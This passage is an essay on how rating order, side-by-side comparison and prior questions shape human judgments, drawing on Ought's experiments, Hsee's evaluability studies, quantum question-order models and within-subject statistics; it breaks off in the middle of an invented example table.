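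Ought, a nonprofit research lab, studied whether people who each know little about the whole of a hard problem could solve it by combining small contributions. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with up to 100 fast copies of herself to help. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can have 100 copies of its own.

The lab's early experiments used real people in place of copies. Ought (2018) described seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 participants worked mainly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a college admissions test. They broke each question into parts and usually had 90 seconds for each part. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours. In another experiment, Relay, each participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for 10 minutes, passed notes to the next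 person, and left. Participants made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved 4. Some might have failed even with unlimited time, so the results don't show that brief contributions can't work.

Unlike Christiano's copies, these contributors weren't memoryless. Many came back, and Ought wanted them to. It found that people needed several attempts to learn how to leave a problem in good shape for the next person, so a contributor used only once would never learn to do it. Ought came to prefer a fairly stable group that could build up expertise.

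A later experiment came closer to the situation of a one-time rater, who sees an item without its surroundings. Ought (2020) had experts write true and false claims about film reviews and support them with short arguments. Judges saw one step of an argument, without the full review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. With the longer arguments and scoring rules chosen afterwards to suit the data, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Other scoring rules did worse, and judges disagreed widely about the same step.

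Some of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the judges couldn't see it. Hiding what came before keeps it from influencing a judge, but it can also remove context she needs to judge well.

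Ought later gave up this line of experiments. In an online question session in August 2022, Ought said the findings had seemed brittle and heavily dependent on the task. When an experiment failed, the researchers couldn't easily tell whether the method was at fault or the task was unsuitable. By then the lab was giving the small steps to language models, in a research assistant called Elicit. Such a system could break down the question of whether a study was double-blind, for example, into smaller ones, such as whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate company, that most of the staff had moved there, and that Ought itself expected to do very little for the next few years.

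## The case for judging items side by side

Some of Ought's judges made mistakes because they couldn't see the rest of a film review. A person who rates a single item lacks a different kind of context if she doesn't know what other items of its type are like. Advocates of side-by-side judgment would therefore show her some alternatives.

Psychologists call it joint evaluation when the same people see the options side by side, and separate evaluation when different people each see one option, as with one-time raters who each see a single item.

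### The dictionaries and the dinnerware

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were music students looking for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group saw both dictionaries and said what they would pay for each. Two other groups each saw only one.

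In *Less Is Better* (1998), Hsee used the same design with 104 students and two sets of dinnerware in a clearance sale, at a shop where sets usually cost $30 to $60. The smaller set had 24 plates and bowls, all in good condition. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The average prices that students offered were:

| Item | Seen alone | Seen side by side |
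|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary, 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| Dinnerware, 24 pieces, all intact | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| Dinnerware, 40 pieces, 31 intact | $23.25 | $32.03 |

In both experiments, the preference reversed between judging the items alone and judging them side by side. The $4 gap between the dictionaries seen alone could have been chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the two modes was highly significant. With the dinnerware, all the differences were significant.

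A music student might reasonably care more about a clean cover than about extra entries. Paying less for the larger set of dinnerware is harder to defend, because it contains everything in the smaller set plus six good cups and a good saucer. Hsee points out that nobody knowingly preferred the worse set, because the students who saw one set didn't know about the other. But a researcher who compared the two groups' averages would conclude that people value the smaller set more, and recruiting more one-time raters would only make the researcher more confident in that conclusion.

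### Why the preference reverses

Hsee's explanation for the reversal, the evaluability hypothesis, is that people give a feature less weight when it is hard to evaluate without a comparison. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad. When they see one dictionary, they go mainly by the cover. When they see both, they notice that one has twice as many entries, and they give the number of entries more weight. The hypothesis also fits the dinnerware result, since 31 good pieces is hard to judge alone but broken saucers are plainly a defect.

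A feature becomes easier to evaluate when people know what values it usually takes. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) asked 294 students to rate a college applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one applicant, who had scored 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400 on an unfamiliar test. Among students who knew only that higher was better, average ratings ranged from 5.1 to 5.8 and did not differ significantly. Students who also knew that the average score was 1,250 gave similar average ratings to the two scores below it (4.6 and 4.7) and higher ones to the two above it (6.4 and 6.8). When students instead knew the best and worst possible scores, average ratings rose steadily with the applicant's score, from 3.0 to 8.3.

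This suggests that a rater may not need to see a second item if someone tells her enough about the scale. Hsee tested this with two CD players, which 202 students priced either alone or together. One held 5 discs and had very low distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had more distortion. Students who saw only one player offered $212 for the low-distortion player and $256 for the other. Students who saw both offered $228 for the low-distortion player and $204 for the other. The reversal disappeared when Hsee told students that distortion on most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Offers for the low-distortion player were then higher by $45 when students saw one player and by $36 when they saw both.

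A researcher could therefore keep one-time raters and give each of them a sentence of background, but the wording of that sentence would then influence every rater. Hsee and colleagues, for example, expect a 20-point gap on a test to matter more to people who think scores run from 550 to 650 than to people who think they run from 400 to 800.

Surveys that ask people to value public goods have the same problem. Hsee and colleagues cite a study by Desvousges and others, who asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds a year from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Giving people a reason to answer truthfully wouldn't fix this, because an honest person may still have no idea whether 2,000 birds is a lot. Frederick and Fischhoff found that people responded much more to quantity when each person valued several quantities.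 They may have understood the quantities better, but they may also have felt they ought to offer more for a bigger number.

### Practice and feedback

Seeing alternatives tells people about the items, but the economist Charles Plott argued in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people also have to learn about their own preferences. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have stable preferences but don't have immediate access to them. On this view, people choose impulsively and inconsistently in an unfamiliar task. With practice, feedback and a reason to take care, their choices become consistent and match their underlying preferences. If this is right, a person's first judgment is likely to be her least reliable.

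The feedback seems important. *Preference Discovery*, a theoretical paper on Plott's hypothesis, cites experiments on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that contradicts the standard theory of rational choice. The pattern became less common with repetition only when participants got feedback. Raters in a long session usually get practice without feedback, since they don't find out how the dinnerware they rated turned out. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to trust a rater's twentieth judgment more than her first.

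Even with feedback, choices don't always settle. People often choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that a little experience in a market removed this inconsistency, but more experience produced the opposite one. If participants had been uncovering preferences they already had, their answers should have stopped changing once their choices and prices agreed.

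In another experiment, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2009) found that repeated trading narrowed the gap between people's buying and selling prices but didn't remove the inconsistency between choices and prices. The same economists had earlier described a rival explanation, shaping, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* Shaping means that people adjust their preferences to the market prices they see. Discovery and shaping can both make judgments steadier, so a rater who has become consistent may have found out what she likes or picked up her preferences from the session. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, describe the evidence for Plott's hypothesis as mixed.

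### Which design is more like everyday life

Defenders of separate evaluation can answer that researchers should study judgments of one item at a time because people usually encounter things that way. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, trace the claim that life resembles a between-subjects design to Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in 1979 and to Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky in 1982. They contrast it with the view of Parducci and Birnbaum, who argued that people who see one item supply their own context, and that different items bring different contexts to mind. In Birnbaum's experiment, a group that rated the number 9 judged it larger than a separate group judged 221. This argument is a reason to distrust comparisons between groups, but it doesn't show that everyday judgments are comparative.

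Stone reports in *How Much are You Willing to Pay for a Product or Service?* that He, Anderson and Rucker argue that researchers can more accurately measure what shoppers will pay by asking them to compare products. A shopper might pay $18 for a Riesling because the Chardonnay beside it costs $15.

People judge some things side by side and others one at a time. Hsee and colleagues observe that most people who want a new car collect several options before deciding, while academics usually take up research projects one at a time. A house-hunter may do both, first comparing the houses on the market and then, if she rejects them all, considering each new one as it appears. People also tend to compare things before choosing and stop afterwards. Someone who tries a dozen pianos in a shop will play only one of them at home. Shafir makes a similar point about policy, where officials write guidelines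 by comparing scenarios but then have to apply them to cases that come up singly. A researcher who wants a realistic design therefore has to decide whether to imitate the situations in which people compare options or those in which they deal with one at a time.

Sometimes the choice of design makes little difference. Lambdin and Shaffer gave 89 students both versions of three well-known decision problems in random order, then compared the students' first answers with all their answers. Both analyses led to the same conclusion on each problem. In one problem, students chose between two programmes against a disease, described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. On first answers, the share choosing the safer programme was 49 percentage points higher when the description was about lives saved. On all answers, the gap was 28 points in the same direction. This doesn't count against Hsee's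 results, because each version of the disease problem gave students two programmes to compare, while the students who saw a single dictionary had no second one to compare it with.

The experiment weakens one objection to showing people every item, that they will guess the study's purpose. When Lambdin and Shaffer asked 72 other students to guess the hypothesis behind each problem, only 7%, 32% and 3% were right, even with lenient marking. Wrong guesses could still have affected the original participants' answers.

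### When comparison misleads

People who see options side by side may give too much weight to differences that they wouldn't notice later. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine that they were selling a book of their own poems. Some considered several sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Others saw one figure each:

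| Copies sold | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Students who saw only one sales figure were about equally happy with 80, 160 or 240 copies sold, but those who compared the figures expected large differences in happiness. They didn't overestimate the difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies. Hsee and Zhang conclude that people tend to overestimate differences of degree, but not the difference between something good and something bad.

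Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments and again found this pattern for the poems. However, FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the overall result as mixed. Birnbaum's objection also applies here, because the students who saw only one figure were in different groups, so a 7 for selling 80 copies may not mean the same as a 7 for selling 240.

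Another of Hsee and Zhang's experiments is less open to this objection. They offered students in China a choice between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the larger chocolate. Other students did one of the two tasks without knowing about the alternative, then rated their experience from −4 (extremely unhappy) to 4 (extremely happy). Those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71, and those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41. The larger chocolate didn't make people significantly happier. Differences in how students used the scale are unlikely to explain why one group was unhappy on average and the other was happy.

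Choosing for someone else didn't help. Hsee and Zhang told another group to pick the option that would make other students happiest, and explained that those students would never know about the alternative. Again, about 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate.

### Which items suit which mode

Comparing items side by side is most useful when the aim is to find the better item and an important feature is hard to judge when an item is seen alone, like the number of good pieces in a dinner set. Hsee and Zhang recommend it for an admissions office looking for the applicants with the most academic potential, and for someone buying a dress for a party, because the guests will compare dresses.

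Separate evaluation better predicts how much people will enjoy something they will experience on its own. Hsee gives the example of a novelist who asks a critic to choose between two versions of a book. The critic may prefer one because of a difference that readers would never notice, since they will see only the published version. For familiar features, it may not matter whether people judge items separately or side by side. When Hsee and Zhang replaced the poetry sales with grades from a professor, students gave almost the same ratings either way.

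It isn't always clear whether people judge better when they see options together or separately. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour with $500 each, 75% found the unequal split more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Comparing the two makes the extra $100 obvious, but a person might still care more about equal treatment, and nothing about the settlements shows that she would be wrong.

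Where comparison helps, its advocates want raters to know the relevant alternatives before they rate anything. Counterbalancing doesn't achieve this. Suppose half the raters price the smaller dinner set first and half price the larger one first. If their first prices match those of Hsee's students who saw one set, and their second prices match those of students who saw both, the larger set would average $27.64 and the smaller one $31.20. The balanced average would still favour the smaller set, which is the worse one, even though raters who had seen both would offer more for the larger. An advocate of joint evaluation would discard the first prices, which are the only ones an advocate of one-time raters would keep.

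## The case that history is part of the judgment

Some researchers argue that people often have no opinion of an item until someone asks for one, and then form an answer from whatever is on their minds, including the questions they have just answered. These researchers doubt an assumption shared by advocates of one-time raters and advocates of joint evaluation, who disagree about which of a person's prices for a dinner set to keep but assume that one of those prices shows what she really thinks it is worth. If the researchers are right, there is no history-free judgment for a better design to recover.

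### Preferences built while answering

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reached this view by studying gambles. In the early 1970s they found that many people rank gambles one way when choosing between them and another when pricing them, the inconsistency that Braga and colleagues later tried to remove with market experience. Someone who recalled a fixed value for each gamble would rank them the same way in both tasks. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences as they answer, so the way a researcher asks the question helps shape the preference.

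Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed how far this can go with ordinary products. They described six products to 55 business students, who first said whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so careless answers could cost them money. The table compares the average offers of the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest:

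| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |

Students with the highest numbers offered about three times as much as those with the lowest, though the numbers had nothing to do with the products. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. An arbitrary number sets the level of the first answer, and later answers are sensible relative to the first. Each student's prices look reasonable on their own, but a researcher who took the keyboard price from students with low numbers and the trackball price from students with high numbers could conclude that the trackball was worth more.

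Perhaps the students didn't know what a keyboard costs and took the number as a hint. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people at MIT an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which has no market price. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine trials, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the sound. People wanted more for longer sounds, but the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. The gap didn't close over the trials, although people heard the sound again whenever their price was low enough. This is some evidence against Plott's hypothesis that practice and feedback lead people to their underlying preferences, though nine trials may be too little practice.

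In another experiment, 90 students priced longer sounds, starting with either the shortest or the longest:

| Length of sound | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

A researcher who used only first judgments would compare $3.78 with $5.16 and conclude that people want $1.38 more for an extra 500 seconds. Averaging over the two orders gives $3.26. Ariely and colleagues had expected this kind of gap. If people have little idea what to charge, they should start near the arbitrary number whatever the length of the sound, then move up for longer sounds and down for shorter ones. On this account, neither figure measures what the extra time is worth to people independently of how the question is asked.

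*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Few people have had to put a price on a noise, but most moral philosophers have thought about the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to kill one person to save five. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of such cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. They then ran a second experiment to test whether expertise or careful thought could reduce the effect.

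Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two cases in random order. One was Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead of five. The other was either Push, in which someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker in front of it, or Drop, in which someone stops it by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

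| Case | Average when first | Average when second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

These are examples of assimilation, because each second rating moved towards the first. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45% when Push came first.

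The philosophers' ratings moved about as much as those of the other academics, and the samples were large enough to detect even a small difference between the groups. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long and gave the two cases the same rating less often, but the order affected their ratings just as much. It also had as large an effect on philosophers who reported having a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second, though this comparison includes only 99 people. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research has confirmed that order affects experts.

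All this is compatible with the first ratings being the philosophers' real views, but the results from those with supposedly stable opinions make that harder to believe. If they had simply reported a view they formed years ago, a case they read a minute earlier shouldn't have changed their answer. Perhaps they had a settled view on whether the act was permissible, but not on which number from 1 to 7 to give it. That could explain small shifts in the ratings, but it doesn't easily explain why so many more people treated the two cases as equal in one order than in the other.

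The evidence on general principles is weaker. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect. In the first study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after considering cases in one order and 46% after the other order. In the second study, the figures were 59% and 62%, with no detectable difference.

### Questions that don't commute

Zheng Wang, a communication researcher, told Inside Science that people cobble together their opinions about complex issues to suit the situation, rather than having them hard-wired. Wang and Busemeyer turned this idea into a mathematical model in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (2013). They used the probability theory that physicists developed for quantum mechanics, in which the order of two measurements can change the results. The approach doesn't depend on whether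 the brain is a quantum computer (Busemeyer and Wang, 2015).

The main example for this view is a Gallup poll from September 1997. Gallup asked half of 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then whether Al Gore was. The other half got the questions in the reverse order. Clinton was rated honest and trustworthy by 50% of those asked about him first and 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%.

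In the model, an arrow of length 1 represents a person's state of mind. Each question has two perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no, and the axes for different questions can point in different directions. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on that answer's axis. Once the person has answered, the arrow lies along the axis for her answer, and it stays there until the next question. Suppose the two "yes" axes are 45 degrees apart, and the arrow's starting position gives her a 70% chance of saying yes about Clinton and a 96% chance about Gore. After she answers either question, her arrow is at 45 degrees to both axes of the other question, so her chance of saying yes to it is 50%.

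Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. Adding 3 and adding 5 commute, but adding 3 and doubling don't. In this model, questions that share a set of axes commute and produce no order effect. Other pairs generally don't commute.

Order effects in the model can vary in size and direction, but the share of people who give different answers to the two questions must be the same in both orders. Write *p*(A yes, B no) for the probability of saying yes to A and then no to B. This prediction, the QQ equality, is:

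*p*(A yes, B no) + *p*(A no, B yes) = *p*(B yes, A no) + *p*(B no, A yes)

The proof is short. Let *P* be the operation of projecting the arrow *S* onto "yes" for question A, and *Q* the same for question B. Projecting onto "no" is then 1 − *P* or 1 − *Q*. Projecting twice onto the same answer is the same as doing it once, so *PP* = *P*. When A comes first, the probability of two yeses is the squared length of *QPS*, which depends on the product *PQP*. The probability of two noes depends in the same way on (1 − *P*)(1 − *Q*)(1 − *P*). Adding these and multiplying out gives:

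*PQP* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *Q*)(1 − *P*) = 1 − *P* − *Q* + *PQ* + *QP*

Swapping *P* and *Q* leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the order of the questions doesn't affect the chance of giving the same answer to both or the chance of giving different answers.

We can check this against the Clinton and Gore poll, leaving out people who didn't answer yes or no. Each cell shows the figure for people asked about Clinton first, followed by the figure for people asked about Gore first.

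| | Gore: yes | Gore: no |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton: yes | 48.99%, 56.25% | 4.47%, 2.55% |
| Clinton: no | 17.67%, 19.91% | 28.86%, 21.30% |

The share of people who gave different answers about the two men was 22.14% (4.47% + 17.67%) with Clinton first and 22.46% (2.55% + 19.91%) with Gore first. The totals differ by only 0.3 points, although the share saying yes to both changed by more than 7. One poll of this size is still a weak test, because the difference has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

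The equality fails for a Gallup poll about whether two baseball players, Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. About 34% of respondents gave different answers for the two players in one order, and 19% did in the other. The interviewers had described each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him. Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality by assuming that only the previous question changes a person's state, so they didn't expect it to hold here.

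Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) ran a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* and found that the equality held well across 70 national surveys, most with more than 1,000 people. The equality requires that when the question order changes, any change in the share answering yes to A and no to B is offset by an equal and opposite change in the share answering no to A and yes to B. Busemeyer and Wang give the correlation between these two changes across surveys as −0.82. Surveys without an order effect satisfy the equality automatically, so the useful evidence comes from those with one.

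### A classical explanation of the same pattern

Wang and colleagues challenged other researchers to explain the pattern with ordinary probability theory. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder responded with what they call repeat-choice models in *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*. In a simple model of this kind, everyone has a fixed opinion of both politicians and answers the first question honestly. On the second question, a random third of people repeat their first answer, and the rest report their real opinion. The share giving different answers is then two thirds of the share whose real opinions differ, whichever question comes first, so the QQ equality holds.

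This model also comes close to the Gallup results. Among people who answered yes or no, 53.5% trusted Clinton when asked about him first, and 76.2% trusted Gore when asked about him first. For the man asked about second, the model predicts 61.0% for Clinton and 68.6% for Gore, and Gallup found 58.8% and 66.7%. Both predictions are about two points too high, which is within sampling error.

In the repeat-choice example, everyone has a history-free opinion that the second answer sometimes hides, whereas in the quantum model a person generally has no definite answer before the question. Both satisfy the equality, so the surveys can't show whether history-free opinions exist. One advantage of the quantum model is that it predicts the equality without any adjustable numbers. My simple classical version can only pull two answers together, so it would need additions to explain a poll in which the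 gap between Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole widened. These are reasons to compare the models further, but they don't justify the conclusion in *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026), which cites the equality and holds that order effects are "not biases to be corrected away".

The quantum model also has trouble with people who give the same answer when asked again. In the 45-degree example, someone who says yes about Clinton and then answers the Gore question has only a 50% chance of saying yes about Clinton again. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, including Busemeyer, argued in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) that the standard quantum model can't account for both order effects and answers that people reliably repeat. Busemeyer and Wang then asked 325 people about one issue, a second issue, and the first again, using 12 sets of issues. In *Is there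 a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017), they reported that the results supported the quantum prediction that the intervening question makes the repeated answer uncertain. But the 2025 review *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* still describes people as typically giving the same answer again.

### Recording the history

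Researchers who think history is part of the judgment would record what each rater saw and answered beforehand, and estimate *f*(item, history) directly. They can't estimate it separately for every history, because with 20 items, about 330 quadrillion sequences could come before any one of them. A practical model replaces the full history with a state, a short summary of whatever affects the next judgment. The judgment becomes *g*(item, state), and a second rule describes how each item or answer changes the state.

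The example of plan A and its hidden shortcut needs only two states, because a rater's score for A depends only on whether she has noticed the shortcut. A researcher who records the state can report both scores instead of one average, and can predict the results of a study without the plan that reveals the shortcut. In the Chinese essay examination, the state could be the number of high marks among a rater's last nine, which has ten possible values.

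A state can easily leave out something important. Ariely and colleagues had 44 students price three different unpleasant sounds. Before each price, the students considered a hypothetical payment, which went from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some and in the reverse order for others. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three amounts. Those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and those who had started with 90 asked for 63, even though the latest amounts, 90 and 10 cents respectively, would have pushed them the other way. A state that contained only the latest amount would not capture this effect of the first one. The two-dimensional quantum model has a similar limitation, because after each answer the arrow keeps no trace of anything earlier.

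*Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements measured by rating scales* extends this kind of modelling from yes-or-no questions to ratings, which are also common in preference labels for AI training. In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the present one, so the modeller has to include any relevant history in the state.

Researchers would still need to randomize the order of items, and to be careful about using a rater's earlier answers to infer her current state. A rater who has just given three high marks may be in a generous mood because of what she read, or she may always mark generously. Assigning items at random makes it easier to tell which explanation is right.

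### Judgments that barely move

Critics can reply that this evidence comes largely from questions on which people are unusually easy to influence, and that many other judgments barely depend on history. In the 1971 Detroit Area Study, different respondents answered different versions of some early questions. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser checked 113 later attitude questions and found significant differences on eight, about two more than chance would produce. This was a mild test because nobody had designed the early questions to influence the later answers, but the same is true of many ordinary surveys.

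Some judgments were stable even in the experiments that support constructed preferences. Ratings of Push moved by only 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The 21-percentage-point change in the share who rated Push and Switch equally could have come from about a fifth of the participants while the rest were unaffected. The students who priced long sounds also ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and neither their social security numbers nor the order of the sounds detectably affected that ranking. They may have had a stable dislike of the noise but no stable price for it.

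Wang and Busemeyer's own theory allows for judgments that don't depend on question order. They expect order effects mainly for new or unusual combinations of questions, and they think people with enough experience of a combination can answer both questions from a single set of axes. If so, a researcher can measure those judgments without modelling the rater's state.

The order of trolley cases influenced even philosophers who were familiar with the problem and believed their opinions were stable. Researchers therefore can't rely on raters to say which of their judgments are settled, and have to test this by showing the same item after different sets of earlier items.

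## What an average over random orders measures

Researchers who show the same item after different sets of earlier items usually report its average rating. When the earlier items affect ratings, that average is still well defined, but it depends on the study's design as well as on what the raters think.

### Why random order gives a weighted average

Suppose each rater judges *n* items in random order. Let *h* be the sequence of items she sees before item *x*. Let *F*(*x*, *h*) be the average rating that the whole population of raters would give *x* after seeing *h*, and let *q*(*h*) be the chance that the design puts *h* before *x*. *F* already includes the effects of anything raters experienced before the study.

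Because chance decides the order, the raters who see *x* after *h* are a random sample of all raters. Apart from sampling error, their ratings average *F*(*x*, *h*), and they make up a share *q*(*h*) of the total. Adding up over all possible histories gives:

expected average rating of *x* = sum over all *h* of *q*(*h*) × *F*(*x*, *h*)

With more raters, the observed average gets closer to this sum. Randomizing the order therefore estimates the history-averaged judgment, weighted by *q*.

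The raters determine *F*, and the researcher determines *q*. The pool of items limits what can appear in *h*, the session length limits how long *h* can be, and the ordering rule sets how often each *h* occurs. Changing any of these can change an item's average even if every rater would still give the same score in the same circumstances.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in experiments where one person's treatment affects other people. For example, a letter urging someone to vote may also influence the people she lives with, so its effect on her may depend on which of them also got one. In *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017) average the effect over all the ways the experiment could have assigned the letters. This average equals the ordinary treatment effect if people don't influence one another. If they do, it may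 depend on the experiment's design. *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026) makes the same point about this average.

*Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) treats the distribution used for averaging as part of the causal question, separate from the design used to collect the data. For ratings, this means a researcher can collect judgments under one mix of histories and calculate the average for another, provided that every history in the second mix also occurred in the first.

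Karwa and colleagues also show why averages are much easier to estimate than judgments under one fixed history. With ordinary randomization, the sample needed to estimate an effect under fixed conditions can grow exponentially with the number of other people who influence each person, while the sample needed for an average over the design's own assignments grows much more slowly. A similar difference arises with ratings. If all orders of 20 items are equally likely, one rater in 20 sees *x* first, but only about one in 28 million sees it sixth, after a particular sequence of five items.

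### The two-condition case

With two conditions, A and B, each average has only two terms. Half the raters judge A first and half judge B first. Let *a* and *b* be the average first ratings, so the effect on first judgments is *t* = *a* − *b*. Second ratings may shift by *p* regardless of the item. They may also change by *c*(B→A) when A follows B, and by *c*(A→B) when B follows A.

| | Judged first | Judged second | Average of both |
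|---|---|---|---|
| A | *a* | *a* + *p* + *c*(B→A) | *a* + [*p* + *c*(B→A)]/2 |
| B | *b* | *b* + *p* + *c*(A→B) | *b* + [*p* + *c*(A→B)]/2 |

The carryover gap, *d*, is *c*(B→A) − *c*(A→B). Subtracting the second row from the first gives *t* for the first period, *t* + *d* for the second, and *t* + *d*/2 for the pooled data, so pooling measures *t* if and only if *d* is zero. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove this in a model where both the treatment effect and the carryover can vary from person to person.

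This condition can hold even when there is carryover. Suppose there is no drift, and after judging either item, half the raters become two points more lenient and the other half become one point stricter. Average carryover is then half a point in both orders, so *d* is zero and pooling gives the right difference between A and B. But every rater's second rating differs from the one she would have given if she had seen that item first, and each item's pooled average is a quarter of a point higher than its average when judged first.

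If *d* isn't zero, a larger sample won't remove the bias. As Liu and Zhang put it, the estimate becomes more and more precise for *t* + *d*/2. Suppose that *t* and *d* are both 1, so the pooled estimate centres on 1.5. In a small study with a standard error of 0.5, the 95% interval would typically run from about 0.5 to 2.5, which includes the correct value of *t*. In a larger study with a standard error of 0.1, the interval would typically run from about 1.3 to 1.7, which excludes that value.

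Pooling can produce a difference between two items that raters would score identically under the same circumstances. Suppose that A makes whatever follows it look two points worse, while B has no effect on the next item. A never follows itself, so only B's ratings drop. Then *t* is 0, *d* is 2, and A's pooled average is one point higher than B's. Sävje and colleagues describe the same problem with an estimand that averages each treatment over a different set of circumstances. That estimand can differ from zero even if no one's own treatment affects them.

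In practice, the average over random orders may differ little from the effect on first judgments. Liu and Zhang reanalysed a survey by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston in which 453 people said how much they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". On a three-point scale, support for "welfare" was 0.289 points lower in the first round and 0.268 points lower in the second. Pooling the two rounds gives a difference of 0.278 points, which is 0.011 smaller than the first-round estimate.

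The proportion of respondents given each order can affect the result. In the same data, about half the respondents had answered the questions in each order. Liu and Zhang duplicated everyone who had been asked about "welfare" first, which made that order twice as common. The simple difference between the two averages fell from 0.278 to 0.269, although nobody's answers had changed. With unequal groups, one wording comes first more often than the other, so drift and shared carryover no longer cancel. Calculating the difference separately for each round and then averaging the two differences still gave 0.278.

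When a study has more than two rounds, Liu and Zhang compare the first with each later one. They call these comparisons "history-marginal", because the later ratings are averages over whatever respondents saw in between.

### The same raters with different companions

An invented example shows how much the surrounding items can matter. Each rater judges either X or Y, never both, along with some companion items that are clearly weak or clearly strong. Only the item immediately before affects her judgment, and all raters score alike:

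| | Seen first | After a weak item | After a strong item |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 8 | 3 |
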